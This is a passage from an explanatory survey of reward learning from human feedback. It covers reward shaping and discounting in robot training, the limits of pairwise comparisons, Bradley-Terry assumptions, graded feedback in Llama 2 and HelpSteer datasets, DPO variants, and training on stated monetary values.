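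Another remedy is to keep the task from ending. Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with 107 people, but sent the robot back to the start whenever it reached the water, so that reaching it led to more chances of praise. For discount factors below 1, success no longer clearly depended on the discount.

Robots with long horizons also learned more about the goal. Of the 19 successfully trained with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 could reach the water from all ten starting squares off the best route. When Knox and Stone blocked that route, nine of the 19 found another way. Only one of 14 did at 0.9, and none did at lower values. Some of the difference may come from where each robot happened to go during training.

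These robots could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone used a planner that concentrated on nearby squares, the robot took an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 with full planning. Squares that had earned praise looked better to the robot than squares it had never visited, so it stayed near them. Fixed-length training episodes also stop a robot from gaining extra steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that such episodes are common when learning from comparisons, but they suit only tasks in which the robot can keep working, or wait, until time runs out.

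Reading scores as advantages makes the position of zero less important. If a trainer is too generous by the same amount to every action in a situation, the excess pushes COACH towards all of them equally, and on average the pushes cancel. This holds when each score affects only the action it refers to. COACH can also let a score affect a long run of earlier actions, which helps when feedback is sparse. E-COACH does this for the whole episode, and on average its updates match those of a method that adds up scores as rewards, so constant generosity would again favour longer episodes.

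Recentring subtracts a typical score from every score. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a running estimate of the average reward and finds that this improves learning in tasks that never end, where it changes only how easily the machine learns. In a task that can end, it also changes which behaviour gets the highest total score, and subtracting too much is as harmful as subtracting too little. For example, a goal might be ten steps away and a pit one step away. If every step scores −1 and the pit scores a further −5, the machine gets −10 for reaching the goal but −6 for jumping into the pit.

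Knox and Stone added such a pit to their grid, closer to the start than the water. Constant criticism was an odd way to teach the original task, but it could work because it made the robot hurry to the only exit. With the pit added, it would teach the robot to fail quickly. At a discount of 0.99, robots that returned to the start after reaching either the water or the pit were significantly more likely to reach the water ten times than robots whose task ended at either one (p < 0.0001).

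One remedy for progress curves is to reward changes in progress instead of progress itself. A robot that moves from 0.3 to 0.6 and back then gains 0.3 and loses it again. Discounting shrinks the later loss, so each loop would still yield a small net gain unless the new value is multiplied by γ before the old one is subtracted. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding rewards of this form never changes which policy is best. The curve can then speed up learning without rewarding loops, but it doesn't determine how much finishing is worth, so the customer still has to supply that number.

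## What comparisons alone cannot reveal about size

People who only compare answers don't state how much an improvement is worth. The Bradley-Terry model infers this from their choices, but Whitfill and Slocum prove that choices between answers to the same prompt can leave it undetermined, however many choices people make.

### Identical comparisons, different best models

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with two chatbots and three prompts. Model A corrects a critical medical error on the first prompt. Model B misses the error but has slightly better style on the other two prompts. Someone comparing the answers prefers A once and B twice, so a count of wins favours B. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2, A's advantage totals 100 and B's totals 0.4.

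The theorem concerns a developer who has to choose among feasible models, meaning those that training can reach. No method that relies only on comparisons within prompts can find the developer's favourite for every possible preference and every set of feasible models. The proof imagines two developers who weigh the prompts differently. With the three prompts above, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose only models A and B are feasible.
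2. The first developer values the medical correction at 100 and each style fix at 0.2. The second runs a writing service and values them at 1 and 2.
3. Both developers prefer the same answer to every prompt, so their comparisons are identical.
4. A training method that receives identical data has to choose the same model for both.
5. The first developer prefers A (100 against 0.4) and the second prefers B (4 against 1), so one of them gets the wrong model.

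More comparisons of this kind don't help, because the two developers would answer all of them alike. They may even agree on the relative sizes of improvements within each prompt. Knowing that partly correcting the medical error is worth half as much as fully correcting it does not show how much either is worth compared with a better poem.

If some feasible model gave the best answer to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to identify it. The theorem matters when improving one answer makes another worse. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs by tracking the loss on 100 validation examples while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The loss measures how badly the model fits the recorded preferences. The average loss fell during training, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose. Some of those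 rises may be ordinary failures to generalise, so this is only suggestive evidence of trade-offs.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. It guarantees that a method will fail some developer, who may not be typical. Comparisons could still work well in practice if people chose more consistently when more was at stake.

### Reading sizes from hesitation

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that they do. Solving its formula for the difference in reward gives

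gap = ln(share choosing the better answer / share choosing the other)

If 73% of choices favour one answer, the gap is 1. At 88% it is 2, at 99% it is 4.6 and at 99.9% it is 6.9.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies which reward functions fit a given kind of data equally well. A reward is partially identifiable if several reward functions fit even unlimited data. The paper proves that unlimited comparisons with Bradley-Terry errors determine the reward of every possible step in a task if people compare stretches of behaviour of any length, including zero. Comparisons without errors are less informative. In some tasks they still determine the rewards up to a common multiplier, because different stretches of behaviour combine rewards in different ways. In others, any change to the rewards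 that preserves their order and leaves zero at zero fits the comparisons equally well.

Mistakes make the data more informative in this model because they reveal the size of a gap. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives that form by assuming that each person judges an answer's true value plus a personal bias. If the difference between a person's biases towards two answers follows a logistic distribution, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula. If it follows a bell curve instead, the same choices imply different sizes. The gap implied when 99.9% of choices favour one answer is 6.9 times the gap implied by 73% under the logistic assumption, but 5.0 times under the bell curve.

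A more serious problem is that hesitation may be unrelated to importance. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected answer in both cases. If 99% do so each time, the model gives both corrections a gap of 4.6.

People may even choose more reliably when less is at stake. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), the chance of choosing the better option depends on this ratio:

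difference in total value / sum of the differences in each respect, ignoring their signs

A spelling fix worth 0.2 that changes nothing else has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, the highest possible, and would have the same ratio if it were worth 0.002. Suppose a medical correction gains 100 in accuracy but loses 20 in readability. Its ratio is (100 − 20) / (100 + 20) = 0.67. People would then choose the spelling fix more consistently, although the medical correction is worth 400 times as much. A Bradley-Terry learner would infer the wrong sizes from these choices, and more data would only make it more confident in them.

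Large reward gaps are hard to measure even if the Bradley-Terry model is right. Under the model, raters choose the worse answer about once in 1,100 comparisons when the gap is 7, and about once in 22,000 when it is 10. Distinguishing these gaps would take thousands of judgments of the same pair, and real datasets usually contain only one.

Sun and colleagues partly resolve this problem. A reward model applies what it learns from one pair to others with similar features, and they prove that its predicted gaps approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, if the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold and the true reward varies smoothly enough. Comparisons involving a thousand different spelling mistakes can therefore stand in for one comparison repeated a thousand times. But the predicted gap would then precisely measure how reliably people notice spelling mistakes rather than how much they mind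 them.

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is enough when a program generates several answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, but not when training has to improve some answers at the expense of others, which is the case that concerns Whitfill and Slocum.

### Choices that span prompts

The theorem applies only to certain kinds of questions, so asking people to make a different kind of choice can avoid its limits. If we ask the two developers whether they would rather have the medical correction or both style fixes, the first chooses the correction and the second chooses the style fixes, and neither has to give a number.

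*An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (2021) describes a formal system built on such judgments, where a person says which of two improvements is stronger. A utility function represents the judgments if a stronger improvement always has a larger difference in utility. Comparing bundles of improvements can make the measurement finer. The first developer would give up the medical correction for 501 style fixes but not for 499, so the correction is worth about 500 style fixes.

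Comparing an answer to one prompt with an answer to another is less useful for this purpose. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model allows such comparisons. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions, people would make fewer mistakes in judging them, because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. But someone who calls a fine poem better than a mediocre medical answer has not said that improving poems matters more than improving medical advice.

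Comparing improvements takes more work, since a person has to read two prompts and four answers. Comparing entire models takes far more. Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two chatbots.

Choices between gambles can also reveal sizes, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s. Suppose a chatbot could give three answers to a question about a drug: one dangerous, one safe but vague, and one complete and correct. We can set the dangerous answer at 0 and the complete one at 1, since the scale's zero and unit are conventions. The user then chooses between getting the vague answer for certain and taking a gamble that gives the complete answer with probability p and the dangerous one otherwise.

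Suppose the user refuses the gamble when p is 50%, refuses it again at 75% and accepts it at 87.5%. Each choice halves the range in which the user's switching point can lie, so seven choices locate it to within one percentage point. If the user is indifferent at 80%, the vague answer is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The improvement from the vague answer to the complete one is therefore a quarter of the improvement from the dangerous answer to the vague one.

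This gamble would not help to distinguish the two developers, because they may agree about every gamble that involves only one prompt. A gamble across prompts would show the difference between them. The first developer is indifferent between a guaranteed style fix and a 1 in 500 chance of the medical correction, because 100 / 500 = 0.2. The second prefers the style fix even to a guaranteed medical correction.

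Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for behaviour over time. Choices between gambles on whole trajectories leave some features of the rewards undetermined, such as their overall scale and the values of steps the machine can never reach. These features do not affect which policy is best in the same environment. But if the machine moves to an environment where it can reach those steps, the choices provide no information about their rewards.

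People's choices between gambles depend on both their sense of value and their attitude to risk. A user who demands an 80% chance may think the vague answer is nearly as good as the complete one, or may hate the idea of a dangerous answer. This mixture is useful for a machine that has to take risks on the user's behalf, but less suitable for weighing one certain improvement against another. People may also struggle to distinguish a chance of 1 in 500 from 1 in 5,000, which matters if some improvements are hundreds of times as valuable as others.

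### Money as a shared unit

Whitfill and Slocum use money to compare improvements across prompts. In a companion theorem, they prove that if people state how much they would pay to replace each answer with each alternative, for every prompt, a reward model fitted to those amounts by squared error will lead to the most preferred feasible model.

The proof assumes that the amount someone would pay to replace answer y with answer y′ equals the difference in their rewards. Reward differences are then in dollars for every prompt. The fitted rewards can differ from the true ones only by a constant for each prompt, which doesn't change the ranking of models.

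No dataset can cover every prompt and every pair of answers, so the reward model has to generalise. The theorem still matters, because plain comparisons within prompts would fail even with full coverage. But the data also have to reflect how often people ask each question. A labeller who rates a single answer will probably not consider how many people will see it. Drawing the prompts at random from real use would correct for this, since common questions would appear more often.

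The theorem also requires the amounts to be accurate and free of consistent bias. The Texas mock jurors' erratic dollar awards suggest that random errors could be large too, at least when different people name the amounts.

The remaining assumption is that value is linear in money, meaning that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. Suppose instead that the value of money to a person is the natural logarithm of what they have left. Someone with $1,000 would then pay up to $95 for an improvement worth 0.1 on that scale and $632 for one worth 1, so an improvement worth ten times as much would draw only 6.6 times the payment. They could never pay more than $1,000, so their budget would cap their answers as the end of a slider does. For payments of around $1 and $10, which are small relative to the budget, the ratio of payments would be very close to the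 ratio of values.

A rich labeller may also offer more than a poor one for the same benefit. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, reasoning that multiplying all rewards by a constant changes nothing. That is true of one person's rewards, but these labellers priced different answers in the training data, so the correction could remove real differences between the answers they saw, as with Ana and Ben. The results would also no longer be in dollars, the intended shared unit.

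They also tried setting a reference improvement at 1 and asking labellers to value everything else relative to it, which gives labellers the agreed reference point that the mock jurors lacked. This method still assumes that the reference improvement matters equally to everyone.

### Stated and actual payment

Nobody in the study had to pay. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing work by Murphy and others as evidence that stated and actual payments do not differ greatly. An earlier version of that work, *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2003), collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, which supports the defence, but the mean was 2.60 because some overstatements were very large.

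Other reviews also disagree about the typical size of the overstatement. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found an average of 21% across 77 studies. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* puts it at a factor of two, and *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* at a factor of 3.2.

If everyone overstated every amount by the same factor, the reward model would still rank all models correctly, because only the relative sizes matter. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the overstatement was larger for more valuable products. They had predicted this because people who don't have to pay can ignore their budgets. Suppose people overstate a $10 improvement by 20% and a $100 improvement by 60%. Twelve of the small improvements are worth $120, which is more than the large one, but people would value the twelve at $144 and the large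 one at $160.

Economists can use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery to give people a reason to answer honestly. A person names the most they would pay for a product, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the person has to buy the product at that price. Misstating the amount wouldn't change the price, but it could lead the person to overpay or miss a good price. The lottery would be awkward to use with chatbot answers because a labeller has to read both answers to judge them, and by then has no reason to buy the better one.

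### When the comparisons come from many people

Whitfill and Slocum treat the developer's preference as the only one that matters. A developer who instead wants to give users the highest average benefit faces a further problem, because a method that pools users' comparisons may fall short of that benefit. Economists measure the possible shortfall with a ratio called distortion. It is the highest average benefit achievable with full information divided by the average benefit the method achieves, in the worst case that fits its data.

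*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) gives an example in which two options are each preferred by half the people, but one provides only a third of the other's total benefit. Half the people value both options at about 0.5 and narrowly prefer the first, while the rest value the first at 0 and the second at 1. The average values are therefore about 0.25 and 0.75.

Random errors of the Bradley-Terry kind reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. They help because people with weak preferences choose less consistently. However, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that populations with different average rewards can produce the same pooled choices unless the choice curve is a straight line.

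In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much this can reduce the benefit. They put everyone's values between 0 and 1 and multiply the difference between two answers' values by a number β before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. With β at 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time.

Suppose a fifth of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. The rest value A at 0 and the other answers at 0.1. When users compare A with another answer, the minority choose A 99.3% of the time and the majority choose it 37.8% of the time. Overall, users choose A about 50% of the time (0.2 × 99.3% + 0.8 × 37.8%). Comparisons between the other answers are also evenly split, so the data don't distinguish A from the rest, even though A has an average value of 0.20 and each other answer has an average of 0.08.

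The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their choices only about four times as far from 50%, because the curve flattens. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many possible answers. This is 1.08 for a β of 1, 2.5 for a β of 5 and about 5 for a β of 10.

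For large β, training on a single Bradley-Terry reward has a worst-case distortion of at least about β, twice the unavoidable amount. If training must also keep the model close to its original behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat in more than half of comparisons, and its distortion never exceeds the formula above.

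These are worst cases, and the ratios depend on where zero is set. Adding 1 to everyone's values in the example would change the averages to 1.20 and 1.08, a ratio of only 1.11, without changing any choices. The calculation also assumes that a value of 1 means the same for everyone, which again raises the problem of interpersonal comparison.

Asking each person for several comparisons would help. If every user in the example compared A with three other answers, and made each choice independently, about 24% would choose A all three times and about 19% would never choose it. If everyone were indifferent, both figures would be 12.5%. The difference would suggest that a small group strongly prefers A. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the distribution of preferences, under some conditions on how people's rewards vary.

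Developers could also collect other evidence of how strong people's preferences are. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates the average preference of an anonymous group from how long people take to choose. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) supplements people's rankings with a limited number of questions about how much they value particular options, and finds that this can reduce distortion well below what any method achieves with rankings alone.

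## Graded feedback in training language models

Developers can also ask how much better an answer is without mentioning money. People who compare chatbot answers for a living often grade their choice as "slightly better" or "much better", and the developer then has to decide how that grade should affect training. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training ignores it. For each pair, the training program calculates a loss, which is a number it tries to make small:

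loss = −ln σ(gap), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

When the preferred answer's reward is 1 higher than the other answer's, the loss is 0.31, whatever grade the person gave.

### A margin or a weight

For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models, Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta's researchers turned the grade into a margin m, which they subtracted from the gap:

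loss = −ln σ(gap − m)

They tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades, and a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the grade outside the logarithm, where it acts as a weight:

loss = −m × ln σ(gap)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The effect is similar to showing the model a "much better" pair three times.

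Suppose a person grades answer A as much better than B, so m is 3. The table gives the loss at three gaps. The number in brackets is the push, or how fast the loss falls as the gap widens. It determines how strongly this pair changes the rewards.

| Current lead of A over B | No grade | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
| 4 | 0.02 (0.02) | 0.31 (0.27) | 0.05 (0.05) |
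| −3 | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |

At a lead of 1, the weight and the margin produce gradients of about the same size. At a lead of 4, the weight's gradient is almost zero, but the margin's is not. At a lead of −3, where the model has the pair badly wrong, the weight's gradient is nearly three times as large as the margin's.

Wang and colleagues prefer the weight partly because the margin gives a high loss of 2.13 to a pair already in the right order, which they think could drive the model away from correct predictions. This can't happen for the pair itself, because the loss always falls as A's lead grows. Any damage would have to come from the model getting other pairs wrong while it widens A's lead.

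Weights and margins also produce different reward gaps when people disagree. Suppose three in four people prefer A to B, and everyone grades their choice "much better". Without grades, the best-fitting gap is 1.1. With weights it is still 1.1, because every vote counts three times. With margins it is 3.7. If the majority instead says "much better" and the minority "slightly better", the weighted votes split 9 to 1 and the gap under weighting rises to 2.2. Weights therefore shift the gap toward the side with stronger preferences, while margins widen it even if both sides feel equally strongly. When everyone agrees, neither method sets an upper limit, and the gap keeps growing until training stops or other pairs limit it.

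### Grades as targets

A soft label does set a limit. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, convert the grade into a number z between 0 and 1 and use

loss = −z × ln σ(gap) − (1 − z) × ln σ(−gap)

This loss is lowest when the gap is ln(z / (1 − z)). If "slightly better" has a z of 0.75, training pushes the gap toward about 1.1 and narrows any wider gap. "About the same" has a z of 0.5 and a target gap of 0, so ties can also be used for training. A plain "better" has a z of 1, which gives the ordinary loss, where training pushes the gap wider without limit.

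The method assumes that the average label for a pair equals the share of people who would prefer the first answer. To make this more likely, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would choose that answer. This gives the grade a clear meaning, but makes it a prediction of how many people would agree. Correcting a spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice would both get a label near 1, so the soft label, like a plain comparison, doesn't capture how much better one answer is.

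Graded feedback reduces noise in the labels. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer. A binary label is then 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also call a tie, scored as 0.5, they could produce the same average by answering 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 40%, with a variance of 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that labels of this kind make a model less prone to fitting noise.

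In their experiments, a large reward model supplied the grades, so the assumption was true by construction. They trained two small models and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 prompts that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 76.7% with plain labels to 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. The larger model's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.8% with three levels, and using five made no difference. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding the third level, which allowed ties. Whether people's grades would help as much depends on how well people can guess what others prefer.

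Regression sets a target for every grade. The loss is (gap − target)², so if "much better" has a target of 3, gaps of 5 and 1 are penalized equally. Regression can also fit scores for single answers, as Wang and colleagues did with helpfulness scores from 0 to 4. The resulting rewards are easy to interpret, since 4 means perfectly helpful. Their best Bradley-Terry model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark, and an answer with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or worse of its pair.

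### An offset in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, treats the rise in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by a constant β, as the answer's reward. It then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the gap:

reward of an answer = β × ln(new probability / original probability)

The formula comes from ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for differing from the original model. The best policy under that penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward / β). Solving for the reward gives the formula above plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels in the gap between two answers' rewards.

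*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) subtracts an offset from this gap, as Llama 2's loss subtracts a margin. Because the rewards are now calculated from the model's own probabilities, the offset controls how far those probabilities have to shift. With β at 0.5, widening the gap by 1 means multiplying the odds of the preferred answer over the other by 7.4.

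The offset is the logarithm of the difference between the two answers' scores. On a seven-point scale, a difference of 1 gives an offset of 0, a difference of 2 gives 0.69 and the largest difference, 6, gives 1.79. Differences below 1, which are possible when a program does the scoring, give negative offsets. At a difference of 0.1, the offset is −2.3 and the loss is already small when the model has no preference between the answers, so near-ties mostly have little effect on training. The logarithm was a practical choice because, in a test with film reviews, it achieved the same reward as the raw difference while changing the model less.

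Amini and colleagues used human scores in one experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one model with offsets and one without, then had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries of 100 posts at five levels of randomness. The model trained with offsets won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. With 100 posts, only the 62% is clearly different from an even split. Offsets did better when a program supplied the scores. In the film-review test, where the aim was positive reviews with little change to the model, offsets produced all the best combinations of positivity and small change with 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, and two thirds of them with 7,500.

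### What annotators mean by "much better"

All these methods depend on the grades being informative, and there is good evidence that they are. Meta's researchers trained a reward model without using the grades, and it picked the preferred answer in 79.1% of "significantly better" pairs, 66.9% of "better" pairs, 59.8% of "slightly better" pairs and 54.5% of the rest. This pattern could only have arisen if the grades reflected something visible in the answers.

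The meaning of a magnitude rating depends on the instructions annotators receive. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA told annotators to use "slightly better" when both answers follow the prompt equally well and are equally correct, so that they differ only in clarity, formatting or taste. "Better" covers clear differences where the weaker answer is still appropriate. "Much better" applies when only one answer is correct, or when only one follows all the instructions. In an example from the guidelines, the prompt asks for a list with lower-case markers, and the answer that uses capitals and gets some facts wrong is much worse.

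Under these rules, a wrong answer about a drug and a wrong answer about a film can both receive the top grade, because the grade describes the type of flaw rather than how much it matters to anyone. The grades give some cardinal information about answers to one prompt, but they don't give developers a common unit for trading one prompt against another.

Annotators also found the scale hard to apply consistently. For each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people chose a grade from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. Their agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues then kept the three closest grades for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those differed by more than two points, and averaged the rest. Kappa rose to 0.843, and to 0.878 after they removed the pairs that averaged out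 to a tie. Some of that rise comes from the selection itself, because keeping the three closest of five grades would increase agreement even among people who answered at random. The filtering still seems to have improved the reward model. Their best model before a final adjustment scored 93.7% on RewardBench, compared with 92.7% when they kept the disputed pairs and 92.3% when they also used every grade.

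The same annotators had first scored each answer separately for helpfulness. The grades correlated at 0.90 with the differences between those scores, which suggests that the annotators were consistent across the two tasks, though they did both in one sitting. They also made finer distinctions when comparing answers, consistently preferring one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

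### What the grades added

Meta's researchers compared the two sets of margins against using no margin. The table gives the share of pairs in which the reward model picked the preferred answer.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
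| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Margins improved accuracy by up to 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and by half a point overall. Tripling the margins barely changed accuracy, but larger margins increasingly split the rewards into two groups at opposite extremes. The margins were meant to teach the model degrees of quality, but they may have taught it to sort answers into good and bad. Meta's researchers warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the rewards. They standardised the rewards before that stage, which would remove a change in overall scale but not the split.

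Wang and colleagues compared margins, weights and regression on the same prompts and answers. These are their RewardBench scores:

| Training loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0% | – |
| Bradley-Terry, no grades | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Bradley-Terry with margins | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry with weights | 92.7% | 93.7% |

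Weights raised the score by about a point, and margins by less. These gains are small and call for caution, especially because the researchers saved several versions of each model and reported the one that scored highest on this same benchmark. When they used the three Bradley-Terry losses in DPO, the resulting chatbots scored almost the same on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts: 52.8% without grades, 52.6% with margins and 52.9% with weights, each with an uncertainty of about three points.

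Training on the separate scores first and the graded comparisons second gave the best result. Replacing the comparisons with differences between the scores gave only 92.9%, so the comparisons seem to have added information that the scores lacked.

RewardBench and Meta's test both measure how often a reward model puts two answers in the right order. A model could become much better at predicting the size of the gap in quality between answers without scoring higher on either test. It could also score higher only because the grades showed which labels were reliable. *ResponseRank* proposes a more suitable measure, the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the gaps, regardless of which answer is better. This requires knowing the true sizes, which is possible in simulations but not with real annotators.

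### Graded data since 2025

Developers still collect grades but often use them cautiously. Liu and colleagues report that for Llama 3, Meta again asked for four grades, then filtered for clear preferences by merging the top two and discarding every pair with a lower one.

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), uses the same rating scale with far more annotators. It contains 40,476 graded pairs from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. After similar filtering, kappa was 0.890. Wang, Zeng and colleagues excluded pairs whose ratings averaged to a tie from reward-model training, although a soft label could use them.

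The distribution of grades in this dataset varies with the type of prompt. For general questions, science and programming, grades cluster around "better" in one direction or the other. For questions in languages other than English, they cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies supplying the annotators may have trained them differently, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, were easier. The first explanation doesn't account for the earlier dataset, whose grades also cluster around zero even though they came from the company that supplied the strong grades in the new one. The second doesn't account for the programming prompts, which came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones but received strong grades.

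The milder grades for the multilingual prompts are correct if the answers really differ less. But if the annotators were just more reserved, training that uses the grades as weights or margins would give too little importance to people who write in those languages.

*ResponseRank* avoids comparing grades between annotators. It ranks each annotator's comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model so that the reward gaps between the paired answers follow the same order. A gap of zero is added at the bottom of each ranking to keep the preferred answers ahead. If one person marks pair A "clear" and pair B "slight", the gap for A should be larger, by any amount. With a single comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. In simulations that used response times to indicate strength, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training while using only 61 to 83% as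 much data, but this does not show how well it would work with people's grades.

In some newer systems, a model outputs the grades instead. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives a probability for each possible rating of an answer, so its output can show uncertainty. The people it learns from only choose between two answers. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), on training AI agents to handle private information, uses human annotations to guide an AI judge or to train a reward model. The system then compares every pair in a group of new answers on a scale from −2 to 2, and each answer's reward is its average result against the others. For example, an answer with results of 2, 1 and −1 gets a reward of 0.67. Averaging assumes that the scale's steps are equal, as Meta's margins and NVIDIA's weights do.

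### Training on stated payments

Money could supply the common unit that these grades lack, and Whitfill and Slocum tested whether using it improves training. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 judgments on pairs of answers from two public collections. Some of the values are relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars. The five labelers were undergraduates and experienced freelancers who earned about $15 an hour, and they estimated that pricing a pair took only 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer.

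Only one labeler judged each training item, so individual errors can't be averaged out. On a small separate set, the labelers agreed with each other about 67% of the time. They received bonuses for agreement, which may have encouraged them to guess what the others would say.

Whitfill and Slocum ran several checks on the data. The first suggests that the amounts make sense at the extremes: one labeler gave 6.34 to replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures, while a pair of answers that both explained the term "nuclear family" correctly got 0.13. A second check is less convincing. The stated values are more tightly bunched than a logistic curve, which Whitfill and Slocum count as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But that model assumes a logistic curve for the errors people make on a given pair, and it does not predict how the true gaps vary from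 one pair to the next.

For training, they applied squared error to DPO's gap, with the stated value as the target:

loss = (gap − stated value)²

On new pairs, the gaps learned this way had 56% less squared error against the stated values than those learned by DPO. Some advantage was likely, because this method, unlike DPO, was trained on stated values.

Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment tested whether putting a money value on answers helps to choose between whole models. To make this feasible, they used pairs of imaginary models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers compared and priced the answers to each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training could adjust only the mix of the two models, and the researchers counted it as a success if the preferred model made up more than half of the mix. Money-based training succeeded in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in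 83.3%, a significant difference (p < 0.01).

With three prompts, DPO in effect takes a majority vote, while the money-based method adds up the amounts. The two methods reached different results in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that the labeler sided with the sum in 32 of these, sided with the majority vote in 4, and rated the models equal in 12. This is the study's best evidence that stated payments capture what matters across prompts. However, the labelers who judged the models had also set the amounts, so they may have tried to be consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

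In the second experiment, a reward model supplied the feedback in place of a human. The money-based method received the exact difference in reward between two answers, while DPO received only which answer had the higher reward. Both methods trained Mistral-7B, a small language model. The money-based method improved the average reward by 50% more than DPO did, and after 2,000 steps it had already passed the level DPO reached after more than 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large differences in reward. Whitfill and Slocum infer that cardinal data would be worth collecting even if only a tenth as much could be collected. The experiment supports this only down to about a seventh as much, and only when the values contain no errors.

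In the third experiment, the researchers trained the same model on the real labels. For the first five rows, they checked whether each trained model ranked the preferred answer in a new pair above the other.

| Test | DPO | Money-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer ranked higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
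| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard, wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

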